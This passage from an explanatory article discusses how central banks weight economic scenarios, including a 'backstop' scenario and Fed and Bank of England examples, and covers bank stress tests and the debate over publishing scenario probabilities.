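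The third step accounts for outcomes the scenarios leave out by adding a "backstop", an artificial scenario with no story behind it. Its distribution is wide, with a 15th percentile as low as the lowest among the alternative scenarios and an 85th percentile as high as the highest. The backstop receives weight if outcomes that the real scenarios barely cover are fairly likely under the reference. It resembles the "all other" branch of a fault tree, except that a calculation sets its share, so people can't forget about it.

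The backstop's weight was 0.27 for the Fed's scenarios of December 2007 and 0.08 for those of December 2018, a much calmer time. A heavy backstop is a sign that staff have missed something, but because it has no story, it doesn't show what they missed. No one could have seen the sign for December 2007 at the time, because the reference came from a statistical method that the New York Fed began publishing only in 2023 and then applied to earlier years.

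### How much depends on the reference

In their 2026 study, Adrian and colleagues repeated the 2007 exercise, without a backstop, using two forecasts that existed at the time. "Credit Crunch" received a weight of 0.24 when the reference was the New York Fed staff's distribution, but 0.01 when it was the survey of professional forecasters. The method can't show which reference is right. If the reference understates a danger, a scenario that describes the danger well will get almost no weight, and a reader could mistake the low weight for evidence that the scenario is far-fetched.

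The 0.24 also reflects the researchers' rule that no alternative could outweigh the baseline. "Credit Crunch" and two optimistic scenarios received the same weight as the baseline, so some of them might have received more without that rule.

In *Making scenarios add up* (Brignone, Goel and colleagues, 2026), Bank of England staff applied the method to Scenarios A, B and C. They dropped the rule about the baseline because none of the three scenarios was a baseline. As their reference, they used a survey of what British firms expected inflation to be in a year's time. Scenario B received nearly two-thirds of the weight, Scenario C a third and Scenario A almost none.

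With all three scenarios, the mixture covered 99% of the inflation risks in each part of the survey's distribution tested. Without Scenario C, coverage fell to 87–89%, and the mixture had much less probability in the upper tail. A reader who saw only A and B, with peaks of 3.6% and 3.7%, would have had little idea how high firms thought inflation might go.

The weights are not probabilities. Scenario C received a weight of a third, even though its energy prices were at about the 95th percentile, because it was the only scenario with the high inflation some firms feared. Taylor considers Scenarios A and B both reasonably central, but A's weight is almost zero because its first-year inflation is similar to B's and it adds little once B is in the mixture.

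Scenario C's weight rose to two-fifths when Brignone and colleagues switched from inflation to interest rates, and from the survey to a distribution based on option prices. They present the method as one input among several and note that policymakers may prefer other weights. The method seems most useful for finding gaps in a set of scenarios and least useful for telling the public how likely each one is.

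### Bank stress tests

Financial regulators instead use scenarios for stress tests, in which they choose a severe recession with falling asset prices and estimate how much each commercial bank would lose. Suppose a bank has £12 billion of capital, the cushion that absorbs losses, and must keep at least £5 billion. It passes if it would lose no more than £7 billion in the scenario. The IMF developed such tests in the late 1990s, and most major jurisdictions made them compulsory after the 2008 financial crisis.

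These scenarios are explicitly hypothetical. As with a reasonable worst case, a regulator can test against a deep recession without expecting one. It needs a rough idea of the odds only when deciding how severe to make the scenario.

Adrian and colleagues contrast stress tests, which "deliberately probe the tail", with monetary policy scenarios, which usually cover large but not extreme risks. They also mention the reverse stress test, in which analysts start from a given loss and work out what could cause it. Starting from a loss gives analysts a clear rule for choosing scenarios, which the Fed staff's alternatives typically lacked.

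### Whether to publish probabilities

One objection to publishing probabilities, also raised in the climate dispute, is that they suggest false precision. A 12% chance of Scenario C would look like a measurement even if the committee's nine members disagreed widely. The Bank of Canada reasoned similarly in April 2025, when it published two scenarios instead of a central forecast and did not say which was likelier. It thought uncertainty about US trade policy would make any baseline look more exact than it was.

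The risk of false precision is a good argument against publishing a single probability such as "12%", but a weaker one against publishing a range such as "between 5% and 20%" or each member's estimate. The Fed already publishes the interest rates each of its policymakers favours, so their disagreement is visible. Taylor suggests that the Bank could support its scenarios with "probabilistic guidance". Private forecasting firms often attach probabilities to their scenarios because clients want them.

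The other worry is that published odds would move markets. Suppose investors expect the Bank's interest rate to be 5.25% in Scenario C and 3.75% otherwise, and give Scenario C a 10% chance. Their average expected rate is 3.9%. If the Bank then published a 30% chance and investors adopted it, that average would rise to 4.2%. Mortgage rates would probably rise too, so the Bank would have tightened financial conditions by publishing a rough guess, without a vote to raise interest rates.

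But the old central forecast had similar effects. Taylor says investors treated the inflation forecast for two or three years ahead as a hint about interest rates, and the committee sometimes adjusted it to send the right signal. He also warns that if central banks offer no central view, markets and commentators will supply one, much as Schneider predicted would happen with climate scenarios published without odds. The New York Fed's staff avoided the problem because outsiders saw their weights only years later, but this also meant the public couldn't use the weights at the time.

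The concern about markets is much weaker when a probability comes from market prices than when it would reveal the committee's private judgement. Bank staff had used traded options to set Scenario C's energy prices at roughly the 95th percentile, so markets would have learned little if the Bank had published that number in April. It would have needed a caveat, because investors pay extra for protection against price spikes and the true chance may have been below 5%. Households and firms would still have learned much more from it than from the phrase "upper tail".
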